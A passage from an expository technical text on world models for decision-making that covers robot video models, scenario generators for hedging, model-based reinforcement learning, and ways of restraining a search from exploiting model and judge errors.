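Li and colleagues had no recordings of what the altered actions would really have caused, but viewers can recognise many impossible outcomes without them. The team had people label defects in about 45,000 videos, trained a network to predict the labels, and used its scores as a reward for training the world model further on altered actions. In a blind assessment by three annotators, faulty interactions fell to 6%. The best rival had 7.5%, but the difference was too small to distinguish the two models on 160 videos. This method checks only whether an outcome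 is plausible, so it can miss errors. For example, a cup that stays in a loose grip looks fine on video even if the real cup would have slipped.

The finished DreamTrue model also predicted robot strategies' success rates more accurately than Ctrl-World. Four strategies attempted three tasks in two visual settings, ten times each, and RoboTwin again supplied the correct outcomes, so no real robots were involved. DreamTrue's predictions were off by 7.08 percentage points on average, compared with 12.92 for Ctrl-World. Of the 144 attempts that failed, Ctrl-World showed 26 as successes and DreamTrue showed 12. Li and colleagues report no such test of DreamTrue before its extra training, so it is unknown how much the altered actions contributed to this result.

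In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected the missing failures on a real robot instead. A vision-language model generated instructions based on the scene, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a general-purpose robot strategy tried to carry them out. The oddly worded instructions often made the robot behave erratically, which helped produce the failures. The system ran unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. Yin and colleagues call this play, although the instructions gave it some direction.

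Yin and colleagues compared models trained on six hours of robot play with models trained on six hours of human demonstrations. Both predicted successful runs about equally well. On missed grasps, the play-trained model had a visual error of 0.066, compared with 0.080 for the demonstration-trained model, on LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two images look. It also predicted slides, slips and collisions more accurately. When strategies were trained further inside the models, the play-trained model raised real success rates by up to 65%. The demonstration-trained model helped less and sometimes made the real robot perform worse, because the search exploited failures that the model had wrongly predicted as successes.

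Varied training data was not enough on its own. A third model, trained on six hours of people playing freely with the same objects, was the least accurate at predicting the success rates of 18 robot strategies, and its videos were often blurred. Yin and colleagues suggest that human play has too little in common with what the robot strategies do. If so, a builder should collect varied data around the behaviour that the search is likely to propose, including its failures, before collecting more general data.

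### When better predictions give worse decisions

World models are usually trained to maximise *likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns to the next states in the data. Likelihood does not depend on reward, so an error in a state that no good strategy visits counts as much as an error when the cup is about to slip. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem and measured it on two simulated control tasks in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

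Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole, let a planner control the cart with each, and compared the reward with the model's likelihood on three sets of data. The correlation was 0.59 on expert runs, 0.34 on data that a learning agent had gathered, and −0.06 on data spread evenly over all states and actions. In this task, accuracy averaged over all states and actions did not predict which models would balance the pole. For 2,400 models of a running robot, the correlations on the same three kinds of data were 0.07, 0.46 and 0.19, none of them strong.

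They also showed that two almost equally accurate models can lead to very different results. They started with a model that gave a reward of 176 on the pole task and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training would rarely produce such a model, but no test of average accuracy would have detected the damage.

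Their first remedy was to give more weight to data near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce. But when they kept only data very close to the path, performance fell, because the planner strayed from the path and the model had no data on how to return. The method also needs a good path in advance, which is usually what the search is supposed to find.

*Value-aware* training instead penalises a wrong prediction according to how much it changes the output of a *value function*, which estimates how much future reward each state leads to. Confusing two states with no expected future reward therefore adds no penalty. But the value function is itself an estimate, and if it is wrong, training gives too little weight to errors that matter.

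A model is *value-equivalent* to reality, for a given set of strategies and value functions, if it gives the correct total of

expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state

for each of them in every state. It may be wrong about everything else. Suppose next week's stock will be 0 or 200 with equal probability, and a model predicts exactly 100. If every unit in stock is worth 5, the expected value is 500 both in the model and in reality, so the error is harmless. Now suppose the shop can sell at most 120 units before the rest spoil. A stock of 200 is worth only 600, so the real expected value is 300, but the model puts it at 500. The predictions have not changed, only the purpose for which the shop uses them.

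DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, uses a related idea. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and promising moves without having to reproduce the board or the screen.

### Training a model on its own predictions

Another mismatch arises because standard training teaches a model to predict the next step from real history, while in a rollout it predicts from its own earlier predictions, which contain flaws absent from the training data. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) show Ctrl-World turning a bowl into a shapeless blob within seconds. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would not contain these flaws either.

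They therefore trained the model on its own rollouts. Starting from one real observation, the model generates between zero and nine short clips, each building on the last, and then 16 alternative continuations. They score each continuation against the recording of what happened, and training moves the model towards the better ones and away from the worse. Varying the number of initial clips exposes the model to slight and severe accumulated error. On the external cameras, the visual error in long rollouts was 14% lower than with the strongest baseline, and in a blind comparison people preferred the new videos 80% of the time.

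The scoring requires a recording, so this method trains the model only on actions that somebody has performed. It makes long rollouts steadier but doesn't extend coverage to other actions. The model can still produce a sharp, steady video that wrongly shows a cup rising after a missed grasp.

### A generator judged by the hedge it produces

Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues work out what accuracy for a decision means in a financial problem in *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* (2026). A bank has sold a call option, so after 20 trading days it must pay any amount by which a share's price exceeds a fixed level, the *strike*. The bank *hedges* by holding some of the shares and adjusting the holding daily, so that gains on the shares offset the payment. In *deep hedging*, a neural network chooses the holding. Real price histories are too short to train the network well, so a generator, which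 serves as the world model, produces artificial ones.

Researchers usually judge such generators by realism, for example by whether extreme daily price changes are as common as in the real market. Hashimoto and colleagues compare the *risk* of hedging strategies instead, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Their *compatibility gap*, Γ (gamma), is the largest difference between a strategy's risk in the real market and its risk in the generated one, over all strategies that the network could learn. They prove that

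excess risk ≤ learning error + 2Γ

The excess risk is how much riskier the trained strategy is in the real market than the best available one. The learning error is how far the trained strategy falls short of the best one in the generated market, because training uses a limited number of paths and imperfect optimisation.

The factor of two appears because the generated market can misstate the risk of both the trained strategy and the truly best one by up to Γ each. Lobel and Parr's limit on the loss from planning in a wrong model has a factor of two for the same reason. The bound allows a crude generator to produce a better hedge than a realistic one if the network learns much more easily from the crude one.

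Matching chosen statistics does not make Γ small. For example, suppose a share starts at 100 and its price moves once. In one market, the price ends at 85 with probability ¼ and at 105 with probability ¾. In another, it ends at 95 with probability ¾ and at 115 with probability ¼. Both markets have a mean of 100 and a variance of 75, so those two statistics cannot distinguish them. An option with a strike of 100 costs the bank 3.75 on average in either market, but one with a strike of 105 costs it nothing in the first and 2.5 on average in the second.

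When the risk is the average loss, the general proof builds such pairs for any number of statistics, m. It takes m + 2 price paths and shifts probability among them while keeping the total probability and the m statistics unchanged. These are m + 1 constraints on m + 2 probabilities, so at least one such shift exists. Unless a strategy's loss is a weighted sum of the statistics plus a constant, the shift changes its average loss for some choice of paths. However, if the checks include the loss of every available strategy, a close match on them guarantees a small gap. A builder can move towards this by adding the losses of some candidate strategies to the usual realism checks.

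A large gap does not necessarily lead to a worse decision. In the example with a strike of 105, changing the holding affects the average loss only through trading costs, which are the same in both markets. The average loss is therefore off by the same 2.5 for every holding, and the ranking of holdings does not change.

Hashimoto and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment to test whether the gap is related to actual losses. The "real" market was a simulation in which volatility changed at random, while the generator kept volatility constant. They held the market and generator fixed and varied the task, using ordinary (European) options and lookback options, whose payment depends on the highest price reached before expiry. To estimate the gap, they searched for the strategy whose risk differed most between the "real" and generated markets. The table gives median results at the lower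 of two trading fees, in thousandths of the initial share price.

| Option | Strike, relative to initial price | Estimated gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| European | 1.00 | 5.1 | 0.38 |
| European | 1.02 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| Lookback | 0.98 | 6.2 | 1.35 |
| Lookback | 1.00 | 6.2 | 1.36 |
| Lookback | 1.02 | 5.2 | 0.70 |

The generator was equally realistic in every row, yet the excess risk varied by a factor of 17. Larger gaps generally went with larger losses, though much of that pattern is due to the difference between the two types of option. The bound, twice the gap, was also very loose, at about 9 to 100 times the actual excess risk across all 12 tasks.

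The second experiment used the Nikkei 225, the Japanese share index. Hashimoto and colleagues fitted four generators to data from 2018 to 2022 and tested the resulting hedges on prices from January 2023 to February 2026. A neural generator was more realistic than the constant-volatility one on all eight of their measures. Across 12 combinations of three kinds of strategy and four tasks, the neural generator gave the better hedge in eight and the constant-volatility generator in four. Realism therefore seems to have helped predict which generator would give the better hedge, but not reliably. The constant-volatility generator, the least realistic on most measures, was part of the best pairing of generator and strategy for two of the four tasks.

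Some of these reversals may be chance. The test period has 771 trading days, which gives fewer than 40 separate 20-day paths, so the worst 5% of outcomes amounts to about two paths. The paper gives no significance tests for the rankings. Hashimoto and colleagues also could not calculate the gap here, because that would require knowing the real market's probabilities. Practitioners don't know those probabilities either, so they have to estimate the gap from real outcomes.

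### One decision or many

Fitting a model closely to one decision can make it worse for the next. In the Nikkei experiment, when one kind of network hedged a European option, the neural generator ranked last of the four at a fee of 0.01% but first at 0.1%. A bank that chose its generator at the low fee would have to choose again when the fee rose. The value-equivalent stock model fails in the same way once spoilage matters.

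A general model trained on broad data avoids some of this, but the data cost more and the model uses part of its capacity on details that no current decision needs. A general model makes sense where rewards, fees or available actions change often, or where several teams share one simulator. A specialised model is easier to justify for a single decision that recurs under stable conditions. Its builder can choose between versions by how well they rank known strategies, measured by a correlation or by MMRV (a score for misordering), instead of by average prediction error.

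Even for a single decision, the strategy being considered changes during a search. Γ covers every strategy that the search could reach, so giving the strategy more freedom can increase Γ but never reduce it. Specialising the model around the current strategy therefore also limits how far the search can safely move before the model needs data from the new strategy.

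## Searching for a strategy inside the model

How quickly a search moves beyond the training data depends on how it uses the model. At one extreme, an agent plans a few steps ahead and observes the real environment after each step. At the other, a training program changes a strategy thousands of times before anyone tries it there.

### Planning afresh at every step

An agent can choose its actions by searching the model each time it has to act. Engineers call this *model predictive control*, and it repeats five steps:

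1. Observe the real state.
2. Propose several sequences of actions, each as long as the horizon.
3. Simulate every sequence in the model and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Improve the proposals, usually by drawing new sequences close to the best ones, and simulate again.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, then return to step 1.

The horizon is usually short, so planners add an estimate of what the last simulated state is worth. With a horizon of three steps, the score of a sequence is

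r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V

where V is the output of a value function for the last state.

Every plan starts from a real observation, so prediction errors do not build up from one real step to the next. If a gripper stops a centimetre to the left of where the model predicted, the next plan starts from the gripper's actual position. However, replanning does not correct the model. Suppose the shop from the pricing example replans every Monday with the same straight-line demand curve. It charges 25, sells nothing, and charges 25 again the following week. It stops only when somebody adds the week without sales to the data and refits the curve.

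The main drawback is the computation needed for each action. TD-MPC2, a planning method from 2024, simulates 512 sequences of three steps and refines them over six rounds, which takes 9,216 evaluations of the model per action. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reduces this to 15 by starting from five three-step sequences proposed by a trained strategy. Because the world model is a neural network, the planner can calculate how changing each action would affect the score, and it adjusts every action once, slightly, in the direction that raises the score. On one test task, Dream-MPC still took about as long per action as TD-MPC2 (18 milliseconds), because a graphics processor simulates TD-MPC2's hundreds of sequences in parallel.

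Over 24 simulated control tasks, Dream-MPC's average score was 20.5% higher than the sampling planner's when both started from the same good strategy. With a weaker starting strategy, Dream-MPC usually did worse than the sampling planner, which tries a wider range of actions. Planning did not always help. On eight robot-arm tasks, the good strategy alone succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 79% with Dream-MPC and 58% with the sampling planner. These figures come from three training runs per task and vary widely between tasks.

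A planner that follows the slope of the predicted score will also follow any slope that comes from the model's errors. Spieler and Behnke therefore compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each, which suggests that the short horizon and the replanning prevented the planner from exploiting the model's errors.

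This is weak evidence for other problems. It covers one task, on which Dream-MPC agents of this type scored only about 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the comparison is little help in judging strategies with high returns. Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel in an average difference. For their other tasks, Spieler and Behnke say the model tends to predict rewards accurately, but they give no comparable figures.

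They did examine the value function on a harder task, in which a simulated dog with 38 controls has to run. TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. The planner simulates only three steps and relies on the value function to estimate all reward from the fourth step on, so errors in that estimate can mislead it even if the model predicts the three steps perfectly.

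### Short rollouts from real states

Training a strategy in advance avoids most of the computation at the moment of acting. Janner and colleagues did this in 2019 with MBPO, short for model-based policy optimisation:

1. Act in the real environment with the current strategy and store what happens.
2. Retrain the model on all the stored data.
3. Pick a stored state at random and simulate the current strategy from there for k steps.
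4. Repeat this from many other stored states, and use the simulated steps to improve the strategy.
5. Return to step 1.

These are called *branched* rollouts because each branches off from a real run. They let the strategy practise the late stages of a task without simulating everything that leads up to them, so errors accumulate over only k steps. Janner and colleagues kept k at 1 on some tasks and raised it to 25 on others as the model improved. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million.

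Even in a short rollout, one wrong prediction can distort the strategy. Suppose the model predicts that a cup rises after a missed grasp. A single simulated step produces the false reward, and the value function then assigns a high value to the states that lead up to the missed grasp. Rollouts that stop before the grasp now also score well, so the error spreads well beyond k steps. MBPO corrects the error when the new strategy misses a real cup and the failure enters the data. The number of updates between real trials therefore matters, as does the length of the rollouts.

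### Training wholly in imagination

In the Dreamer line of agents, which began in 2020, the strategy learns only from simulated experience, or "imagination". The procedure is:

1. Train a world model, including a predictor of the reward, on recorded experience.
2. Simulate the current strategy from recorded states.
3. Train a value function on the simulated rewards.
4. Change the strategy in the direction that raises the estimated value, and repeat from step 2.

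Like MBPO, the first Dreamer alternates short simulations with new experience from the real environment. In the implementation that Spieler and Behnke used, it simulates 15 steps at a time and collects a new real episode after every 100 updates.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, trained without returning to the real environment. It learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of human players, improved its strategy inside that model, and played the real game only during testing. It was the first agent trained this way to obtain diamonds. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts.

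One set of recordings can support any amount of practice, with no risk to equipment. But this also gives the search the most room to exploit the model's errors. If a false prediction raises the simulated return, training keeps pushing the strategy towards it until training ends, because no new data correct the error. Each update can also take the strategy further from the recorded behaviour, into states that the recordings cover less well. Dreamer 4 limits this by penalising the strategy for moving away from human play.

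### Practising in generated video

Many current robot strategies are networks that take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve them further, but it needs many attempts, so several teams now run it inside a video model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, describe such a loop around their video model, Prophet:

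1. Give the strategy a starting image and an instruction, and let it choose a short series of movements.
2. Generate a video clip of what those movements would cause.
3. Show the strategy the end of the clip, let it choose the next movements, and continue until the episode ends.
4. Ask a second network, the *judge*, whether the finished video shows success, and give a reward of 1 or 0.
5. Compare the rewards within a group of such episodes, make the actions in the successful ones more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, and start again.

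The comparison in the last step is known as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Each episode gets a weight, called its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If three of eight episodes succeed, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.3 and each failure about −0.8. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the strategy learns nothing from the group.

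Zhang and colleagues trained Prophet on a large mixture of robot recordings and then adapted it to each setting. They report that success increased by 5–17% on public benchmarks and 24–30% on real robots. The real trials are the stronger evidence, because the video model has no influence on what happens in them. These trials cover one type of arm and four tasks, with the objects starting at different points on a fixed grid.

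The real-robot training also assumed that the arm always went exactly where the strategy sent it. Besides the image, the strategy received the arm's position, which the simulation updated by adding up the commanded movements. This calculation gives the wrong position when a real arm presses against a table or a heavy object.

### The judge as a second weak point

A physics simulator can check directly whether a cup is on a plate, because it stores the position of every object. A generated video consists only of images, so the search needs a learned judge, whose errors it can exploit along with the video model's.

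A failed attempt can earn a reward in two ways. In model exploitation, the video model wrongly shows the cup rising after a missed grasp, and the judge correctly labels that video a success. In reward hacking, the video correctly shows the cup still on the table, but the judge labels it a success, an error that a more accurate video model would not prevent.

GRPO can give a judge's rare errors a large influence on the strategy. Suppose a task is so hard that all eight episodes in a group fail, but the judge accepts one. The average reward is 0.125, and the false success gets an advantage of about +2.6, twice what each real success got in the earlier example. Although the judge was right about the other seven episodes, the update pushes the strategy strongly towards the behaviour it wrongly accepted. If the judge accepts that behaviour again, later updates reinforce it further.

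On the LIBERO benchmark, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge trained on videos from the physics simulator worked poorly on Prophet's videos, which look different. So they ran the same actions in both and trained a new judge to predict from Prophet's video whether the attempt succeeded in the physics simulator. This judge can learn to correct for some of Prophet's regular mistakes, for example by treating a suspiciously easy lift as a failure. But it learns only from mistakes that appeared during data collection, and the strategy keeps changing afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call the method a workaround, and report that the rewards remained noisy and that training was more stable on some tasks than others.

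For the real robot, they had too few labelled failures to train a judge, so they gave a large general-purpose vision-language model 20 frames from each video and written criteria for success. The model judged each video five times, and they used the majority verdict. If each verdict had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 6% of the time. However, voting does not help when something in the video misleads the model every time.

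The judge's criteria can also be a weakness. In one task the robot must pull a tissue out of a box, and the instructions to the judge accept a partial pull if the tissue visibly moves outwards, so a strategy that pulls the tissue halfway out can earn the full reward. In the sample answer that Zhang and colleagues print, the judge describes the tissue as first becoming visible at step 35, but cites step 30 as evidence that it was clearly separated from the box. The final verdict may still have been right, but the reasons given do not support it well.

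### Success measured inside and outside the model

Measuring a strategy's success without the video model or the judge, before and after training, shows whether the strategy has exploited either of them. Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrimeSim* on ten LIBERO tasks. They trained a robot strategy for 200 updates inside their own video model, in groups of eight episodes. They used the LIBERO physics simulator only to test the strategy, and the simulator determined success from its own record of the objects.

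| Where success was measured | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeSim, with the learned judge | 60.1% | 71.9% | 11.8 |
| LIBERO, with its own check | 61.7% | 73.2% | 11.5 |

Exploitation would have raised the first row more than the second. The two gains are almost equal, so there is no sign of exploitation after 200 updates. This result applies to the video model and the judge together, because an error in either would have affected the first row.

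In a separate test, Davies and colleagues ran eight fixed strategies from the same 300 starting states in both simulators. PrimeSim ranked all eight correctly, and its estimates of their success rates were off by 2.8 points on average. Another video model, fine-tuned on the same tasks, underestimated the success rates of the three strongest strategies by 12 to 18 points. The training experiment is the harder test because an update can move a strategy towards whatever the model overrates, which can't happen when the strategies are fixed.

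Their judge counts an episode as a success if it accepts any single frame, which would make a longer search riskier. If the judge wrongly accepted one frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, a failed 200-frame episode would have an 18% chance of counting as a success. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but a strategy needs to produce only one misleading view to earn the reward. Requiring several accepted frames in a row would remove isolated errors.

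Davies and colleagues deliberately kept the training short because they aimed only to show that the method works. They write that their limitations section discusses the risks of longer optimisation, but it does not. The reference was itself a simulator, and PrimeSim's training data included LIBERO recordings. Davies and colleagues consider it an open question whether the model is accurate enough to improve a strategy for a physical robot.

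### Setting how hard the search pushes

A search's opportunity to find errors in the model depends largely on how many candidates it compares, how many updates it makes and how long the horizon is.

Comparing more candidates increases the expected overestimate of the winner's score, but the number of candidates alone is a poor way to compare this risk across methods. Five sequences that follow the slope of the score may exploit an error that hundreds of random ones would miss. The candidates' starting points also matter. When Spieler and Behnke replaced the trained strategy's five proposals with 512 random ones and allowed five rounds of improvement instead of one, the score on a humanoid running task fell from 531 to 7. Most of that loss may be due to the difficulty of finding good values for 24 controls at once, rather than to exploitation.

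The risk from updates depends on how many have occurred since the model last received real data from the current strategy. Two hundred updates in one uninterrupted run are riskier than four runs of 50 with new data after each.

A horizon can be too short or too long. In Spieler and Behnke's comparison, an earlier planner that looked one step ahead did worse than the first Dreamer's unaided strategy on three of four tasks. Longer horizons and more rounds of improvement also lowered the score on some tasks, and Spieler and Behnke suspect that the model becomes inaccurate beyond the horizon used in its training.

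A team can choose the horizon before searching. It sets aside some complete recorded runs, replays their actions in the model, and measures the error in the predicted total reward after 5, 15 and 50 steps. If these errors are 1%, 4% and 20%, and an improvement of 5% would be worth having, 50 steps is too long and 15 is the most the team should consider. The recordings show only past behaviour, so the error for a new strategy will probably be larger. The safe-horizon formula covers new strategies, but it assumes the worst case and needs an error bound that is rarely available.

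The numbers of candidates and updates are harder to set from recordings, because their effect depends on what the search finds. A team can instead run a pilot in which a physics simulator stands in for reality. The team trains a video model on data from the simulator, searches for a strategy in the video model, and tests that strategy in the simulator after 50, 100, 200 and 400 updates. If the return in the video model keeps rising after 200 updates while the return in the simulator falls, the team sets a limit below 200 for the real project. This assumes that the pilot model's errors are similar to those of the model the team will use later.

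Fixing the settings in advance also protects the final result from the optimizer's curse. If a team tries ten settings on a real robot, with 100 trials each, and every resulting strategy has a true success rate of 60%, the best measured rate will average 67% or 68%. If the team has to compare settings on the real robot, it should run new trials with the chosen setting and report only those.

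## Restraining the search where the model is unreliable

Limiting the number of candidates or updates restrains a search everywhere, even where the model is accurate. A more selective restraint acts only where the model is likely to be wrong. It requires estimating where the model is unreliable and deciding how much weight to give that estimate, and either judgement can be mistaken. Researchers developed most of these restraints for *offline reinforcement learning*, where the only data available is a fixed set of recordings.

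### Disagreement among several models

The usual estimate comes from an *ensemble*. An engineer trains, say, five networks on the same records, each from different random starting weights and often on a different random sample of the records. Training makes their predictions similar where data are plentiful, but elsewhere the predictions can differ widely. At a price of 12, five demand models might predict sales of 75, 76, 76, 76 and 77, and at a price of 20 they might predict 20, 30, 45, 55 and 60. The standard deviation of the predictions, written u, is 0.6 at a price of 12 and 15 at a price of 20.

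Disagreement between models measures missing knowledge rather than randomness. Five models of a fair coin all give heads a probability of one half, so they agree even though the next toss is unpredictable.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, checked the uncertainty estimate on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained an ensemble of five models on recorded walking, then fed its predictions back in as inputs to predict further ahead. The prediction error grew with each step, and the disagreement among the ensemble's members rose with it.

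Comparing an ensemble's members cannot reveal an error they all share. If the shop fits five straight lines to its noise-free records, the lines are identical. At a price of 25, all five predict a revenue of 1,250, but the real revenue is zero. Adding members helps only with errors that differ between networks. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles of 100, 20 and 5 on 12 sets of recordings of simulated running and hopping robots. The resulting strategies averaged 80.1, 71.6 and 65.9 respectively, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score.

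### A penalty on doubtful steps

The simplest way to use the estimate is to subtract a multiple of it from every simulated reward:

penalised reward = r − λu

The number λ (lambda) sets how much reward the penalty subtracts per unit of uncertainty. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) introduced this pessimism penalty for learned models, and the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the generic formula.

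In the pricing example, let u be the number of units by which the price exceeds 12, the highest price on record. Above 12, the search then maximises

100p − 2p² − λ(p − 12)

The slope, 100 − 4p − λ, is zero at p = 25 − λ/4. If this value of p is below 12, the search stays at 12.

| Penalty λ | Price chosen | Revenue in the model | Revenue after the penalty | Real revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0 |
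| 20 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,040 | 400 |
| 40 | 15 | 1,050 | 930 | 1,050 |
| 60 | 12 | 912 | 912 | 912 |

A penalty of 40 gives the best real price, but the shop could not have found that value from the model or the records. In the model, revenue is highest with no penalty, whether or not the penalty is subtracted, and the records cover only prices where the penalty is zero. If demand had stayed on the straight line, the best penalty would have been zero, and a penalty of 40 would have cost the shop 200 a week.

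Yu and colleagues give a condition under which the penalty is safe. At each simulated step, the model may move the strategy to a better next state than reality would, which overstates the return by γ times the difference between the two states' true values. These overstatements, added up over the steps the strategy takes in the model, account for the whole gap between simulated and real return. If the penalty at every step is at least as large as the overstatement there, the penalised return cannot exceed the real one, so maximising it raises a guaranteed minimum for the real return.

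The guarantee can require a penalty that cancels almost all of the reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the effective horizon is 100 steps (a discount factor of 0.99), and the model puts 1% of the probability on wrong next states. The model can overvalue a wrong next state by up to 100, so the penalty has to be 0.99 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.99 per step. Over the horizon the penalties add up to 99, which is the original limit from the simulation lemma. A strategy that earns the full reward at every simulated step therefore has a guaranteed return of only 1 out of 100.

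The condition also requires an upper bound on the model's true error, which nobody has. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate the error from the variance that the networks predict, and engineers choose a much smaller λ by trial and error. The shop's best penalty also breaks the condition. At a price of 20, a penalty of 40 subtracts 320 from the predicted revenue, but the model overstates revenue by 800. To cover the error at every price, λ would have to be about 123, and the shop would then keep its price at 12. The penalty of 40 works only because the search stops before it reaches the prices where 40 is too small.

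On the walking robot, Li and colleagues found the same two failures. With λ at 0.5 or less, strategies earned high rewards in the model but collided with things or failed to walk when tested outside it. With λ at 2 or more, they became too cautious. A value in between worked, and finding it required tests outside the model. Excess caution seems to be common. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the recordings include expert runs. Ni and colleagues list scores that partly support this, with MOPO reaching 82, 91 and 113 on three datasets that mix mediocre and expert runs.

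### Ending the rollout in unknown territory

MOReL, also from 2020, ends a simulated run with a low reward if u exceeds a threshold. In the shop, thresholds of 0, 3 and 8 units above the highest recorded price give prices of 12, 15 and 20. The price therefore depends on the threshold, which is another setting the shop doesn't know how to choose.

A large enough false reward can outweigh a penalty. A hard stop avoids this problem because the run collects no further rewards, true or false, once it has ended. But a hard stop also prevents a strategy from taking a few doubtful steps and returning to familiar states, which a penalty allows, as Yu and colleagues point out.

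The low final reward is essential in tasks that penalise every step. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches its goal, 50 seconds away. If entering unknown territory ended the run without a penalty, the search would send the robot there at once to avoid losing 50 points.

### Lower values instead of lower rewards

COMBO, from 2021, leaves the rewards alone and changes how the value function learns. Training minimises

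prediction error + β × (average value of simulated steps − average value of recorded steps)

The second term lowers the values of steps that occur in simulation and raises the values of steps in the records. For a step equally common in both, the two effects cancel. COMBO therefore needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty, which is useful where ensembles are unreliable. But it also lowers the values of steps that the model predicts correctly if they are missing from the records.

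*Conservative objective models*, from the same year, apply this idea to one-shot design problems, such as choosing a molecule or the shape of a part. There are no steps to simulate, and a network predicts a design's score directly. The training loss is

prediction error + α × (average predicted score of searched designs − average predicted score of recorded designs)

The training program generates the searched designs by starting from recorded ones and repeatedly changing them in the direction that raises the predicted score. Training then lowers the prediction at the false peaks that a later search would find. With a small α some false peaks survive, and with a large α the best predicted design is one already on record. The network must also be flexible enough to lower these peaks without fitting the recorded data worse. The shop's problem is of this one-shot kind, but a straight demand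 line cannot drop at 25 without fitting worse between 8 and 12.

These early methods are not strong by current standards. Ni and colleagues list average scores of 66.8 for COMBO and 70.3 for MOPO on the 12 datasets of running and hopping robots. The best average in their comparison is 83.6, for VIPO, a 2025 method that still uses a penalty but calculates it from inconsistencies in the value function.

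### A worst-case model chosen by an adversary

An ensemble also offers a way to be cautious without a penalty. The search can judge each strategy by the model that is least favourable to it:

choose the strategy with the highest value of (lowest return over all plausible models)

Suppose strategy A earns 100, 90 and 20 in three models, and strategy B earns 60, 55 and 50. A has the higher average, 70 against 55, but the worst-case rule picks B because its lowest result is 50, compared with 20 for A.

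Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game between two networks. One chooses the actions and is trained to raise the return. The other chooses which of three learned models produces the next state at every step, and is trained to lower the return. He also tried a weaker adversary that picks a model at random some of the time. On small test tasks such as balancing a pole, he reports better performance than from trusting the learned model. RAMBO, also from 2022, goes further by retraining the model itself to be unfavourable. It averages 68.9 in the comparison by Ni and colleagues.

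An adversary that switches models at every step can be more pessimistic than any of them. If each of three models predicts that a machine breaks down in a different kind of weather, the adversary makes it break down in all three, a world that none of the models describes. It can also be too mild, because it can only choose among the errors that the ensemble contains. The worst of the shop's five identical lines still recommends 25. (The same rule works for scenarios that people write down themselves.)

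### Staying close to a trusted strategy

An anchor requires no estimate of the model's error. The search maximises

simulated return − β × divergence from the anchor

where the anchor is usually the strategy that produced the data or one that has worked in practice. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. In one situation, it is the sum over all actions of

new probability × log(new probability / anchor's probability)

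and the search averages it over the situations that come up. If the anchor chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a new strategy that chooses evenly has a divergence of 0.51, and one that reverses the probabilities has 1.76. If the anchor never takes an action, any use of it makes the divergence infinite.

An anchor that resembles the recorded behaviour keeps the simulation near states that the records cover. Dreamer 4 uses human play as its anchor. But an anchor also discourages departures whose outcomes the model predicts well, so a poor anchor keeps the search near a poor strategy unless the team updates the anchor as real results come in.

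Divergence measures how much behaviour changes, not how much harm the change could do. Suppose the anchor takes some action once in a million steps, and the model wrongly gives it a reward of 100,000. Raising its frequency to once in a thousand steps adds about 100 to the average simulated reward per step, with a divergence of only 0.006. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, when errors are heavy-tailed, a strategy can gain unlimited measured reward with almost no divergence and without any gain in true value.

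Many training methods also *clip* their updates, which limits how much one update can change an action's probability. Hundreds of small updates can still move the strategy far from where it started, because each begins from the previous one's result, so clipping does not act as an anchor.

### Restraints in generated video

Robot teams that train strategies inside video models have tried two different remedies for unreliable video. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026) tries to reduce the amount of unreliable video the search learns from, and uses no penalty.

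Some of WoVR's rollouts start shortly before the point where the robot usually fails. The model then has to predict only the decisive contact, not the long approach, where errors would build up. Jiang and colleagues also update the model once during training. They first train it on 1,500 runs of the original strategy and improve the strategy inside it, then record 1,000 runs of the improved strategy and train the model further on those.

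On two groups of LIBERO tasks, Spatial and Object, the original strategy succeeded in 50.0% of attempts and the full method in 82.5%. Success fell to 79.7% without the late starting points, and to 77.5% when all 2,500 runs came from the original strategy instead of the mixture, so using the new strategy for 1,000 of the runs added five points. Before the update, success in the video model kept rising while success in LIBERO's physics simulator lagged behind. The gap narrowed afterwards. On a real Franka arm, successes rose from 46 to 72 out of 90 trials, and on a less precise arm from 14 to 26 out of 90.

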